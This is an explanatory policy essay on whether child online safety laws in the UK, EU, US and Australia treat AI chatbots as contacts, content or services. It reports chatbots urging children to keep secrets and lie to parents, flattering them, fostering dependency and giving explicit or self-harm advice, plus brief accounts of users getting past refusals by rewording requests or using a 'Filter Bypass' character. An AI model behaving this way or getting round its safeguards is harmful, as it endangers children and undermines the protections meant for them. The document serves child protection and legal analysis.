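# How child online safety law classifies AI chatbots: contacts, content or services

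## Chatbots, children and how online safety law decides what it covers

Online child safety law requires companies to protect children who use the internet. Legislators wrote most of it to deal with strangers who message children, harmful material that children see, and services that connect people, publish their posts or collect their data. A chatbot is software that answers users in natural language, and the chatbots discussed here use a generative AI model to compose each answer. A child can use the same chatbot as a homework helper and as a friend. It converses as a stranger might, it displays text as a website does, and a company runs it as a service. Whether a law covers it depends on how that law defines what it regulates, and many of these definitions are older than the technology.

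### How a chatbot produces an answer

Older chatbots chose from replies that a developer had written, so anyone could find out what they might tell a child by reading the list. A generative chatbot has no such list because it produces its replies with a large language model, a program whose developers have used vast amounts of text to adjust billions of numerical settings until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. When a child sends a message, the company's software adds it to the earlier conversation and to the company's written instructions, which may include a name and a personality for the chatbot. The model calculates a probability for every fragment that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with an element of chance. The software then adds that fragment to the text and the model calculates again, repeating the process a few hundred times to produce a reply.

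A chatbot generates its reply when the child asks, rather than retrieving a stored page, and the same question may produce a different reply tomorrow. For *Me, myself and AI* (2025), researchers at the British online safety organisation Internet Matters posed as a 15-year-old girl and twice asked My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, for advice about a first sexual experience. Once, it answered with explicit detail. The other time, it declined, then answered in part after the researchers reworded the request.

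The reply is also not a message from a person. Nobody at the company reads the question or chooses the words. The company shapes the reply indirectly and in advance, by choosing the training text, the kinds of answer to reward in further training, the written instructions and the filters that block some output. Internet Matters describes one side effect of these choices, called sycophancy, in which a model that developers reward for seeming helpful and friendly can end up agreeing with whatever the user tells it.

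The child also influences what the chatbot says, because the model uses every earlier message to compute its next reply. According to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, ran 180 test conversations on ten AI systems and found that mainstream chatbots were more likely to produce potentially harmful replies the longer a conversation went on. The conversations had at most ten prompts and the researchers did not observe children, so the finding does not show how often children receive such replies.

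### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Most children in the UK now use AI chatbots. Ofcom, the UK regulator for communications and online safety, published the latest figures in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026). It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% had turned to one for schoolwork or homework, and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports these figures and notes that children could give several reasons. A Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026) adds, from the same survey, that 35% of the child users opened a chatbot every day, and that just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played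 with one, which included asking it to behave like a person.

Other surveys give lower totals, partly because the questions differ. In *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*, Forrest (2026) reports that 60% of 2,087 teenagers polled "currently" used generative AI, a stricter test than any use in six months. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots. Of all those surveyed, 54% had used them for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

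Companionship is a minority use wherever researchers have asked about it, but the minority is not tiny. Ofcom's figure of 9% of users equals roughly one in fourteen children who are online. This may be an undercount, since a child who asks a chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to her might well report that as seeking advice, or not report it at all. The surveys cannot show harm because they record only what children say they do, and a child can enjoy an hour talking to a fictional pirate without becoming attached to it.

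Vulnerable children who use chatbots are more likely than other child users to do so because they want a friend. Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025, and classed as vulnerable those who receive special educational support or need professional help for a physical or mental health condition. Among chatbot users, 16% of the 133 vulnerable children had talked to one because they "wanted a friend", against 4% of the 499 others. Each percentage represents only about twenty children, so the fourfold ratio is less reliable than the direction of the difference, which other answers in the survey support. For example, 17% of vulnerable children had used character.ai, an app for conversation with invented personalities, against 6% of the rest. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a similar pattern in England,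 where nearly 3% of the adolescents in one study had used chatbots for mental health support, with markedly higher rates among marginalised and vulnerable young people.

A user's age also matters legally. Most providers, the companies that offer chatbots to the public, set a minimum age of 13. Yet 58% of the 9- to 12-year-olds in the Internet Matters survey had used a chatbot, and none of the three products its researchers tested checked the age a user typed in.

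### Four kinds of online risk

In 2009, long before children had chatbots to talk to, the research network EU Kids Online sorted online risks to children into content, contact and conduct. UNICEF, the European Commission and the OECD adopted the scheme. Livingstone and Stoilova (2021) revised it in *The 4Cs* and made contract a full fourth category. The network had added contract in 2018 as companies made more money from children's data. Livingstone and Stoilova define risk as the probability of harm, so a child who sees pornography has run a risk but may not be harmed. The table pairs their definitions with the role that Better Internet for Kids, a European Union programme, assigns to the child in each category.

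| Risk | The child's role | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Recipient | The child engages with or meets potentially harmful material | Pornography, gore, extremist material |
| Contact | Participant | An adult, known to the child or not, starts a potentially harmful interaction | Grooming, stalking, radicalisation |
| Conduct | Actor | The child witnesses, joins in or suffers harmful behaviour, typically among peers | Bullying, sexual pressure, self-harm communities |
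| Contract | Consumer | The child is party to a harmful commercial or other arrangement, or others exploit the child through one | Gambling, scams, profiling, persuasive design |

Some risks, notably those to privacy, health and fair treatment, cut across all four.

Under the scheme, a chatbot that gives a 13-year-old instructions for extreme dieting looks like a content risk, with the child as recipient. If it instead flatters her over several weeks, asks her to confide in it and turns the talk to sex, the experience is very like contact, but the definition of contact requires an "adult-initiated interaction", and no adult has initiated anything. Contract fits better than one might expect because it covers persuasive design and the commercial use of what a child confides, though "consumer" is an incomplete description of someone who believes she is talking to a friend. Conduct fits worst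 because the chatbot is not a peer.

Livingstone and Stoilova would not see this as much of a problem, because they expected risks to overlap and hybridise. They wrote that risk arises between the child's agency and that of others, a phrase they used broadly enough to include automated processing and the design of a service. Researchers can put one case under two headings, but a statute has to be clear about whether it applies.

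### From definition to liability

A regulatory statute usually begins by defining the kind of service it covers. This definition is the scope test, and a company has duties under the statute only if its product meets the definition. Those duties might include assessing risks to children or obtaining a parent's consent. A regulator can then examine how the company performs them, and a breach exposes the company to liability, which can mean a fine, an order to change the service or, under some laws, a claim by the person harmed.

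The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers user-to-user services, where one user can encounter content from another; search services, which let users search more than one website or database; and services that publish pornography. Providers in scope must assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine those that fail to do so. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) concludes that, on this reading, many standalone chatbots are not covered.

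Whether the Act covers a chatbot does not depend on how dangerous the chatbot is. A provider outside its scope owes no risk assessment under the Act, and the regulator, Ofcom, has no breach to investigate or fine. Ofcom wrote that it can "only take action on online harms covered by the Act" and that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament.

Other laws can cover a chatbot that one statute misses, so several need examining side by side. A chatbot outside the Online Safety Act still has to comply with data protection law. Courts can also hear claims about defective products or careless design without deciding whether the chatbot is a search service, as in the lawsuit that followed the death of the Florida teenager Sewell Setzer. But such a claim ordinarily comes after an injury, and the family has to bring it. Duties to assess risk apply beforehand and cover every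 child who uses the service, but they don't apply to a chatbot outside the statute's scope. Even when a chatbot is in scope, the duties may not suit it. A duty to take down harmful posts, for instance, does little about a sentence that one child read once.

### Four more laws, four more tests

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places its main duty to protect minors on online platforms, which are hosting services that store users' information and spread it to the public at the users' request. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines, and national authorities supervise most of the others.

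Two of the laws focus on children's data. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to commercial online services that are aimed at children under 13 or that knowingly collect their personal information. These services must generally get a parent's consent before collecting it, and the Federal Trade Commission is the main enforcer. The UK Children's Code (formally the Age Appropriate Design Code) sets 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including strong privacy settings by default. Because the Code is part of data protection law, it mainly concerns how a service handles a child's information rather than what a chatbot tells the child.

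Several US states, including New York and California, have instead passed laws about companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can sustain a personal or emotional relationship with a user. The definition varies by state, so a product can be a companion chatbot in one state but not in another.

### Five test products

The five products below show how much depends on these definitions. They are simplified versions of products that companies offer or could readily build.

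The search assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that looks things up. When a child asks about the causes of the First World War, the software searches the web, passes what it finds on several sites to the model, and returns a summary with links. The child can also ask the same chatbot about a quarrel at school.

A standalone chatbot, as the term is used here, talks only with its user, does not search the web and offers no way to share its answers with other users. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which Internet Matters called ChatGPT standalone because it is not part of another app. ChatGPT is classed here as a search assistant because it can search the web. Ofcom described chatbots that meet the narrower definition and cannot generate pornography as outside the Online Safety Act.

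On character apps such as Character.ai, users write AI characters, which are chatbots with a name and a personality, and publish them for other users to talk to. Each conversation is private, but a stranger may have written the character's personality and may not have had a child's interests at heart. In 2025, Internet Matters found a character on Character.ai named "Filter Bypass", whose purpose was to help users get around the app's safeguards. It had had more than 180,000 interactions.

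The in-app character is a chatbot inside a social network, made by the company that runs the network. Snapchat's My AI is close to this. It appears in the app as a friend would, and for many users it is pinned to the top of the chat list. People on the network send one another messages and pictures, but a conversation with the character includes only one human.

The last example is the talking toy, a stuffed animal with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. It sends the child's speech to a model and plays back the answer in a cheerful voice. It has no screen for a parent to glance at, and a parent probably set up the account. The child who owns it may be four years old, half the age of the youngest children in Ofcom's survey.

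A single model could run all five. Suppose each one tells a lonely child that her parents would not understand and that she should keep these talks secret. Although the words are the same each time, most of the scope tests depend on facts that differ, such as whether the software consulted any websites, whether another user wrote the character, whether anyone else could come across the exchange, and what happened to the recording of her voice.

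## Chatbots as contacts

In child protection law, contact means that someone communicates with a child or obtains the means to do so, though the statutes share no single definition. Criminal law punishes adults who send children sexual messages, online safety rules limit who can message a child, and COPPA protects the child's contact address. Nearly all of these rules assume that the other party is a person, as does the 4Cs scheme, in which a contact risk begins with an adult. A chatbot is not a person, but it can flatter a child and ask her to keep secrets, and it is not obvious how far rules about people can apply to it.

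### Grooming offences need an offender

In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. IICSA, the official inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, described a common online pattern in which the offender makes contact on a public social media platform, builds a rapport, and then suggests moving to private or encrypted messages. Some offenders then arrange a meeting, while others stay online.

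Since April 2017 an adult can commit a crime in England and Wales without arranging any meeting. The Serious Crime Act 2015 created the offence of sexual communication with a child, which is now section 15A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 and carries up to two years in prison. A prosecutor must prove that:

- a person aged 18 or over intentionally communicated with another person;
- the adult did so to obtain sexual gratification;
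- the communication was sexual, or the adult intended it to encourage the child to make a sexual communication;
- the child was under 16, and the adult did not reasonably believe otherwise.

If a chatbot describes a sexual act to a 14-year-old, the message counts as sexual, because the test is what a reasonable person would make of it, "regardless of any person's purpose". The child is also under the offence's age limit. But there is no offender, because the chatbot is not a person, has no age and obtains no gratification.

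A prosecutor might look for someone behind the chatbot to charge. The engineers who trained the model did not communicate with the child, and they presumably worked for pay rather than sexual gratification. The company can count as a "person" in English law, but Parliament did not have companies in mind when it wrote "aged 18 or over". The best candidate would be a man who sets up an AI character to draw sexual messages from children and reads them for pleasure. He arguably communicates through the character as he might through a letter, and the offence would be his, but most conversations between children and chatbots involve no such person.

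### Keeping strangers out of a child's messages

Ofcom's anti-grooming measures apply earlier, before an adult has sent anything. Its draft consolidated code of practice for user-to-user services recommends them for services at high risk of grooming and for large services at medium risk, to the extent that they can already tell which users are children. By default, these services should not suggest children's accounts to other users as connections or include children in connection lists that others can see. They should also hide children's locations. Children should receive direct messages only from accounts they are connected to, and a connection with an adult's account counts only if the child requested or accepted it. When an account messages a child for the first time, the service should tell the child so and explain how to block or report the sender.

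These measures are still developing. Ofcom (2026) announced in May that Snap, Meta and Roblox had agreed to do more to stop strangers contacting children. On 16 November Ofcom sent the government further draft amendments on default protections for children, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

These measures concern who may contact a child. Snapchat's My AI appears in the chat list without the child adding it. If a stranger's account appeared in the same way and began sending messages, the service would not be following Ofcom's default. But the default covers messages between user accounts, and a chatbot run by the network itself does not fit easily into that category. Extending the default to chatbots would do little to help, because it would have no further effect once the child tapped "accept", however the conversation went.

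The UK government's newer plans also separate strangers from chatbots. In June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) announced that under-16s would no longer be able to communicate with strangers on gaming and some other services. It defined this as methods for "unknown users" to contact and talk with children, and covered chatbots in another chapter, under different rules. A practical reason to separate them is that every chatbot is unknown to a child at first, so a ban on unknown contacts that included software would keep under-16s from all chatbots, including homework helpers. That would conflict with the government's decision against age limits for general-purpose chatbots.

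### COPPA's "online contact information"

COPPA, the US law on children's data, uses "contact" in a narrower sense. The Federal Trade Commission's rule under the Act defines "online contact information" as an email address or similar identifier that "permits direct contact with a person online". One example is a username on a messaging service. These identifiers count as personal information, so COPPA's parental consent requirement covers them. This offers some protection against strangers, who cannot write to a child whose address they do not have.

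A chatbot does not need a child's email address to talk to her, because she opens the app and starts the conversation. If the app asks for her address when she registers, COPPA covers it, as it would in any other app subject to the law. The definition of contact information does not depend on whether a person or a program later writes to her. The name she uses to find the chatbot is not contact information, because it does not lead to a person. COPPA's duties on how a company handles what a child tells it are more relevant to chatbots than its coverage of contact information.

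### When a bot counts as a user

The UK Online Safety Act 2023 contains a rare rule that lets software take the place of the second person in an interaction. Elsewhere the Act treats a user as an individual or an organisation, as in section 227. The exception is in section 55, which defines user-generated content, the material that triggers most of a user-to-user service's duties. Content qualifies if a user generates, uploads or shares it on the service and another user may encounter it there. Section 55(4) adds two rules about software.

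Under paragraph (a), whatever a user produces with "software or an automated tool applied by the user" is that user's content. A user who has a program write their posts is responsible for them in the same way as a user who types them.

Under paragraph (b), the bot itself can count as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and it is not "controlled by or on behalf of the provider of the service". A bot that reads and replies to posts meets the first condition. One that only announces the weather each morning may not, but under paragraph (a) its announcements would still be the content of whoever set it up.

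A bot counts as a user only for the purpose of deciding what is user-generated content. A court could not convict the bot itself of grooming, and the legal duties fall on the company that runs the service. Section 55 exempts live one-to-one speech "between two users" from regulation, but an outside bot that calls a child through a social network is apparently not a user for the purpose of that exemption. Unless a court treated the person behind the bot as the second user, the network would have duties about the bot's call but none about the same call from a human stranger.

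### The same character, run by two different companies

An AI character named Maya could befriend a 13-year-old girl on a social network, send her increasingly intimate messages over two weeks, and ask her not to tell her parents.

Suppose first that an outside developer runs Maya through an ordinary account. Maya counts as a user because the software reads teenagers' posts and answers them, and the network does not control the software. The girl is another user who may encounter Maya's messages on the service. The exceptions for emails and text messages do not cover a social network's direct messages, so what Maya sends is regulated user-generated content. Ofcom's default on direct messages also works here, because Maya has an account and the girl would have to accept the connection.

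Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reaches a similar result through paragraph (a). It notes that the user must apply the tool but need not control it, so the rule seems to cover someone who hires a chatbot from another company. It makes no difference that software wrote the messages when the network judges whether they are harmful to children. The network would find it harder to establish that they are illegal, because a grooming offence requires intent, which the network would have to infer and which Maya does not have.

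If the network runs Maya itself, or a contractor does so on its behalf, the character fails the condition on control. Maya's replies don't qualify under paragraph (a) either. Even if the girl arguably applies the tool by typing to it, the replies would then be her own content, and no other user encounters them in a private chat. Winston Taylor concludes that the output of accounts the provider controls is not user-generated content, whether software or people run them. Messages typed by an employee posing as Maya would also fall outside the definition, although a grooming prosecution might then be possible because there would be a person to prosecute. The firm leaves open how fully the network's risk assessment must cover such a character, given that the risks to assess are those of user-generated content.

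So the network has duties about Maya's messages when a stranger's software sends them, but few or none under these provisions when the network's own software does. The exclusion made sense in a statute that Parliament wrote largely to make companies answer for what other people post, but it makes less sense when the company also provides the chatbot friend.

Character apps fall between the two cases. A user writes the personality, but the company runs the model and the filters, so who controls the output is debatable. Section 226 of the Act treats the person who makes an automated tool available as controlling the content it generates. Here that would be the company, but Parliament limited the rule to two subsections of section 226. Ofcom treats anything a user-made character produces for other users as user-generated content, and paragraph (a) supports this because the user who wrote the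 character applied the tool.

The Crime and Policing Act, which Parliament passed in May 2026, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. These regulations could cover the network's own Maya. But they would depend on something being illegal, and without an offender there may be no grooming offence.

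### Should the law treat a chatbot as a contact?

The argument for doing so is short:

1. Contact harm comes from a responsive party that gains a child's trust.
2. A chatbot is such a party.
3. So the duties that protect children from harmful contacts should apply to chatbots.

The premise about trust fits grooming, where everything after the first message depends on rapport, but it does not fit all contact harm. A stranger can send a child an obscene picture without first gaining the child's trust. Groomers build trust to get something else, such as photographs, a sexual exchange or a meeting. A chatbot can supply the sexual exchange, but it cannot meet the child in person. The premise therefore fits the manipulation better than the abuse that may follow it.

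Whether a chatbot is a "party" depends on how strictly the word is defined. Chatbots plainly respond. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines companionship by its effect on the human, so the care a companion seems to give or receive need only appear real to that person. Some children experience the exchange this way. A 13-year-old girl told the British helpline Childline, in a comment the government published, that role-playing sexual scenes with a character "feels more real" than seeing more explicit material online. In its July response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that 80% of those who answered its full consultation saw particular risks where chatbots mimic friendship. People chose whether to respond, so the figure measures concern among those interested in the subject and is not evidence of harm.

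The best evidence on this premise comes from *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, for which Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 253 chat logs from 11 Americans aged 13 to 21 who used Character.ai. They interviewed 26 people, five of them in a pilot. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology each read up to four of eight excerpts chosen from the logs.

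Several participants recognised a groomer's methods in the characters' messages. One character had told a young user, "Don't tell anyone," and another encouraged lying to parents. A third gave its age as 14, but one participant thought it wrote like an adult grooming a child. An age gap between character and user also caused alarm, as did a character that introduced physical intimacy the young person had not asked for. Some parents feared that a seemingly safe romance with software would make a child less wary of a real adult who tried the same approach.

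Twelve participants thought romantic role-play with chatbots could be acceptable for young people under some conditions, often as practice for real relationships, while six rejected it for anyone under 18. The study shows that informed adults see grooming-like behaviour in real transcripts, which supports the comparison with a human contact. But it did not measure what happened to the young people afterwards, so it does not show whether the resulting harm is similar.

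Parents tended to react to a single event, such as a flirtatious remark or a mention of suicide, while experts gave more weight to repetition and duration, such as whether a teenager kept returning to self-harm or had begun to depend on the character. The law of contact is closer to the parents' view, because one message can complete the offence under section 15A and Ofcom's default on direct messages applies at the start of a connection. If the experts are right, a chatbot can do harm over weeks even if no single message would alarm anyone.

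A stricter meaning of "party" would require an aim, which weakens the comparison with a groomer, who wants something from the child. A chatbot produces the next likely words, and any aim is the company's. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for user engagement, and they list such objectives among the possible causes of harmful behaviour. Their causal claims are hypotheses for others to test. But if a company trains a chatbot to prolong conversations, and the training reinforces secrecy and flattery because they have that effect, a child may encounter some of a groomer's techniques even though nobody intended to groom her.

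Much chatbot use does not fit the contact category, since most children who use chatbots do not go to them for company. A child who asks for help with fractions has not gained a contact in any useful sense, although the same software could become one if the child later turned to it out of loneliness. Applying contact duties to every chatbot would therefore cover a great deal of harmless use, while applying them only once a relationship had formed would require some way to detect it.

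Even if both premises hold for some chatbots, the conclusion faces an objection. Contact duties work mainly by keeping dangerous people away from children, but the company itself supplies the chatbot, so there is no such person to keep away. If a network had asked the girl to approve its own Maya character before the character could write to her, it would have followed Ofcom's procedure but done very little to protect her.

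Although this is a good reason not to copy the existing measures, it is a poor reason to impose no duty. A school must keep strangers out of the playground, but we expect it to take more responsibility for its teachers, because it hires them and can tell them how to behave. Similarly, a social network can only guess what a stranger intends, but it writes its own character's instructions, can record the character's conversations, and can change how the character behaves towards every child at once. The network's control over Maya takes the character outside section 55, but it is also the best argument for holding the network responsible.

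Classifying a chatbot as a contact implies a duty to supervise the character's conduct, with less emphasis on access. A few existing measures would carry over. The law could forbid a character to message a child who has not started a conversation, and the notice shown with a first message could state that the child is talking to software and explain how to block it. Hiding her list of connections would not help. The larger task would be to detect secrecy, pressure and growing dependence over time, which would require a person or other software to examine what she writes.

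Parents and experts disagreed about this too. The parents whom Yu and colleagues interviewed wanted notifications about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, with summaries of risky conversations. The experts preferred to alert others only in a crisis and otherwise to rely on safeguards aimed at the young person. Their caution has some merit, since participants in the same study thought that some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they fear that a person would tell others.

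## Chatbot output as content

Rules about contact are written for conversations with another person, which makes them hard to apply to chatbots. Content rules mostly avoid this difficulty because they start from what a child reads, sees or hears. A message that encourages self-injury can harm a child whether a classmate or a program composed it. The Online Safety Act's duties about illegal content are an exception, because the provider must also consider somebody's state of mind. All the Act's content duties apply only to services within its scope, which excludes many standalone chatbots.

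### Three classes of harmful content

Parliament divided content harmful to children into three classes. The table lists the kinds of material in Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025) and the main duties that the *Online Safety Act 2023* places on user-to-user services children are likely to use.

| Class | Material | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography, with an exception; encouragement of or instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it |
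| Priority | Abuse or incitement to hatred based on characteristics such as race or disability; bullying; serious violence; encouragement to take harmful substances; dangerous stunts | Protect children in the age groups judged to be at risk |
| Non-designated | Any other kind that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of UK children | Protect children in the age groups judged to be at risk, and tell Ofcom which kinds are present and how common they are |

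Suppose a user-written character on a character app talks to a 13-year-old girl about food. Instructions for extreme dieting would be primary priority content. If the character mocked her body, the message might be bullying or body stigma content, which is one of two kinds of non-designated content that Ofcom has identified. (The other is content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair.) A remark that she looked happier in last year's photographs would probably belong to no class, though she might take it much as she would the mockery.

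The Act excludes some risks from the non-designated class, including risks from how someone performs a service featured in the content. This wording seems to fit an advertisement for bad therapy better than a conversation in which a chatbot poses as a therapist and gives bad therapy, though a provider might try to use the exclusion for such a chatbot.

The duties require proportionate systems and processes, so one harmful reply does not by itself prove a breach. On a social network, those systems can find and remove an uploaded post before most children see it. A chatbot's provider has only the moment between generating and displaying a harmful reply to catch it, so it has to rely mainly on training, written instructions and filters that check each reply before the child receives it.

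For primary priority content, the provider must also use highly effective age checks, unless its terms of service prohibit that kind of content for all users. This exception is less reassuring for a chatbot than for a social network that deletes banned posts, because the chatbot's provider would be banning content its own model may still produce. The provider must apply the ban consistently and still has a duty to prevent children from encountering the material.

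### Illegal content and the mental element

Providers have further duties about illegal content, which protect adults as well as children. They must use proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds, called priority illegal content, and must swiftly take down any illegal content they learn of. To do this they need a way to decide what is illegal without waiting for a court. Section 192, in *Part 11 Supplementary and general*, of the Act, supplies one:

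1. The provider considers all the relevant information reasonably available to it. What is reasonable depends partly on its size and on whether people or software make the judgement.
2. It considers whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including mental elements such as intention.
3. It considers whether it has reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. If it does, it does not treat the content as illegal.
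4. For content generated by a bot, it considers the conduct and state of mind of a person "who may be assumed to control the bot", or of the actual controller if it knows who that is.
5. If the inference of an offence is reasonable and no defence appears likely, the provider must treat the content as illegal.

Suppose an outside developer runs the AI character Maya on a social network, and Maya urges a girl to injure herself. Intentionally encouraging or assisting serious self-harm is an offence, and Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025), a transcript from a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, records support for making it a priority offence. The network can find the encouragement in Maya's words, but it has to look to the developer for the intention. It has good reason to infer an offence if it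 discovers that he instructed the character to push unhappy users towards self-harm, but not if he marketed Maya as a cheerful companion and nothing suggests that he wanted this reply.

So section 192 can be applied to a malicious developer but is hard to apply to one who was only careless. The girl would still have some protection, because encouragement of self-injury is also primary priority content, regardless of intention. The children's duties would not protect an adult who received the same message from Maya.

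There is dispute over how far the rule about bots solves the problem. The law firm Winston Taylor argues that the Act does not expressly settle whether a chatbot can have the necessary mental element, or whether its actions can be attributed to the provider or user. The firm points to section 59(12), which allows bot-generated content to amount to an offence but deals with conduct and leaves the mental element open. This seems to understate section 192(7), which directs the provider to consider a human's mental state. But the subsection does not specify whose mental state matters when one company trained the model, another runs the service and a user wrote the chatbot's personality. Nor does it explain how to determine what any of them intended when none of them foresaw what the chatbot would write.

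Winston Taylor finds it easier to attribute intention when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when a generative model produces its replies. Someone wrote each reply a rule-based chatbot could give, and may well have meant it.

On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords debated a government amendment that would let ministers change the Online Safety Act by regulations. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, set out assurances he would need before supporting it, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. One was that the regulations would "explicitly disapply the requirement to prove human intent for AI-generated content". He argued that a bot has no intention to harm but that its makers can design it to cause harm. He also wanted the regulations to define control across the whole chain of companies that supply an AI system.

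Removing the mental element would prevent a provider from escaping its duties merely because nobody meant what the model produced. But the mental element helps to distinguish a real threat from a villain's threat in a school play, and encouragement to self-harm from an awkward attempt to discuss it. If providers had to judge the words alone, they might block a good deal of fiction and some helpful replies. A middle course would be to ask what intention one would infer if a person had written the same words in the same conversation. Fiction would still count as fiction under that test, and a careless developer could not rely on its own lack of intent.

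The Lords also debated a harsher remedy from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, who proposed making it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that the Lords approved her amendments on the same day, although the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, asked whether the engineer, the employee who released the chatbot, or the chief executive would face the penalty of up to five years in prison. Lord Clement-Jones's proposal about intent raises this question less sharply, because nobody can be convicted under section 192, which determines what a provider must treat as illegal.

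The Crime and Policing Act, as passed, gives the government power to make regulations. Winston Taylor notes that the minister must report by 31 December 2026 on progress towards using it. The power is limited to illegality, so if the regulations leave the mental element unchanged, a reply that no one intended may still fall outside them, however dangerous it is.

### Pornography from the provider itself

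Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* contains a separate rule for pornography that a provider publishes. Unlike the duties about user-generated content, it covers private conversations with the provider's own chatbot. Under section 79, a provider publishes pornographic content even when an automated tool generates it in response to a prompt and only the user who wrote the prompt can see it, however briefly it appears.

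If the service has sufficient links with the UK, the provider must use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally encounter the material. It must also keep a written record of how the checks work and publish a summary. These duties have applied since 17 January 2025.

Part 5 does not cover content that is only text, even if the text comes with emojis or a harmless animated image. Ofcom says it applies to pornographic images, video and audio, including those published through chatbots. Sexual role-play that a chatbot types to a child is therefore outside Part 5, but the same script in a synthetic voice could be covered. The distinction made more sense for erotic stories on a website than it does for a chatbot that exchanges messages with a child.

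Ofcom's best-known case about a companion chatbot relies on sections 12 and 36 rather than Part 5. On 15 January 2026, the regulator opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs the companion service joi.com. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), Novi may not have used highly effective age checks to keep children from pornography, as section 12 requires, and may not have properly assessed and recorded whether children were likely to use the service, as section 36 requires.

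Ofcom's case page still listed the investigation as open in June 2026. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, Novi can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom already fined one generative AI service over age checks in November 2025: Itai Tech, whose site Undress.cc produced fake nude images.

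Section 12 sets duties for user-to-user services, so the Novi case may test whether a character's output in a private chat counts as user-generated content. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, doubts that it does if no other user can encounter it. A pornographic image that fell outside section 12 for this reason could still fall within Part 5, which covers pornographic images the provider publishes and excludes only those that are user-generated. Like section 12, Part 5 requires highly effective age checks. No equivalent rule would cover a written message about self-harm that fell outside section 12.

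### Australia's rules for AI companions

Australia has applied content rules directly to companion chatbots. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered six codes that industry bodies had drafted. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* lists generative AI services and companion chatbots among the services the codes cover, along with app stores, games and pornography websites. The duties began on 9 March 2026, according to Particle.news' *Australia Registers Enforceable Online Safety Codes Targeting AI Chatbots and Harmful Content*.

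According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, the central rule is that if a companion chatbot can generate sexually explicit material, high-impact violence or self-harm material, its provider must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to that material. The provider can check age at login or at the point of access, or can instead prevent the chatbot from generating the material. Companion chatbots must offer appropriate crisis and mental health information, and a company that breaches a direction to comply may face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million (eSafety, 2026). A service with a companion feature must also separately assess the risk that the chatbot will generate harmful content, according to *Digital Duty of Care*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird.

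Under this rule, coverage depends on what the chatbot can produce. A companion that talks privately to one user is covered even if it never searches the web and no other user sees its replies. The British and Australian rules are more alike on enforcement, since both focus on a provider's systems. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says that the regulator will pursue systemic failures rather than single incidents, and lists AI chatbots among the regulator's first priorities for 2026. eSafety found that the companion services Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators. An American legislature that copied the codes would also have to consider whether chatbot output is protected speech.

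The codes still regulate types of material. eSafety warns parents that AI companions can lead to dependency, withdrawal from other people and excessive spending, all of which can happen without any sexual, violent or self-harm messages. A provider could block all the listed material and still have a 12-year-old user who stays up until two in the morning because her companion seems sad when she leaves.

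### Harm without a harmful message

Content rules work best on replies that are dangerous in themselves, which chatbots sometimes produce. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and held structured conversations about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that the first dangerous advice came within two minutes. In a larger test using the model's programming interface, 638 of 1,200 replies were harmful, according to Commbox's *Fake friend*. When the chatbot refused, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming the request was for a friend or a presentation.

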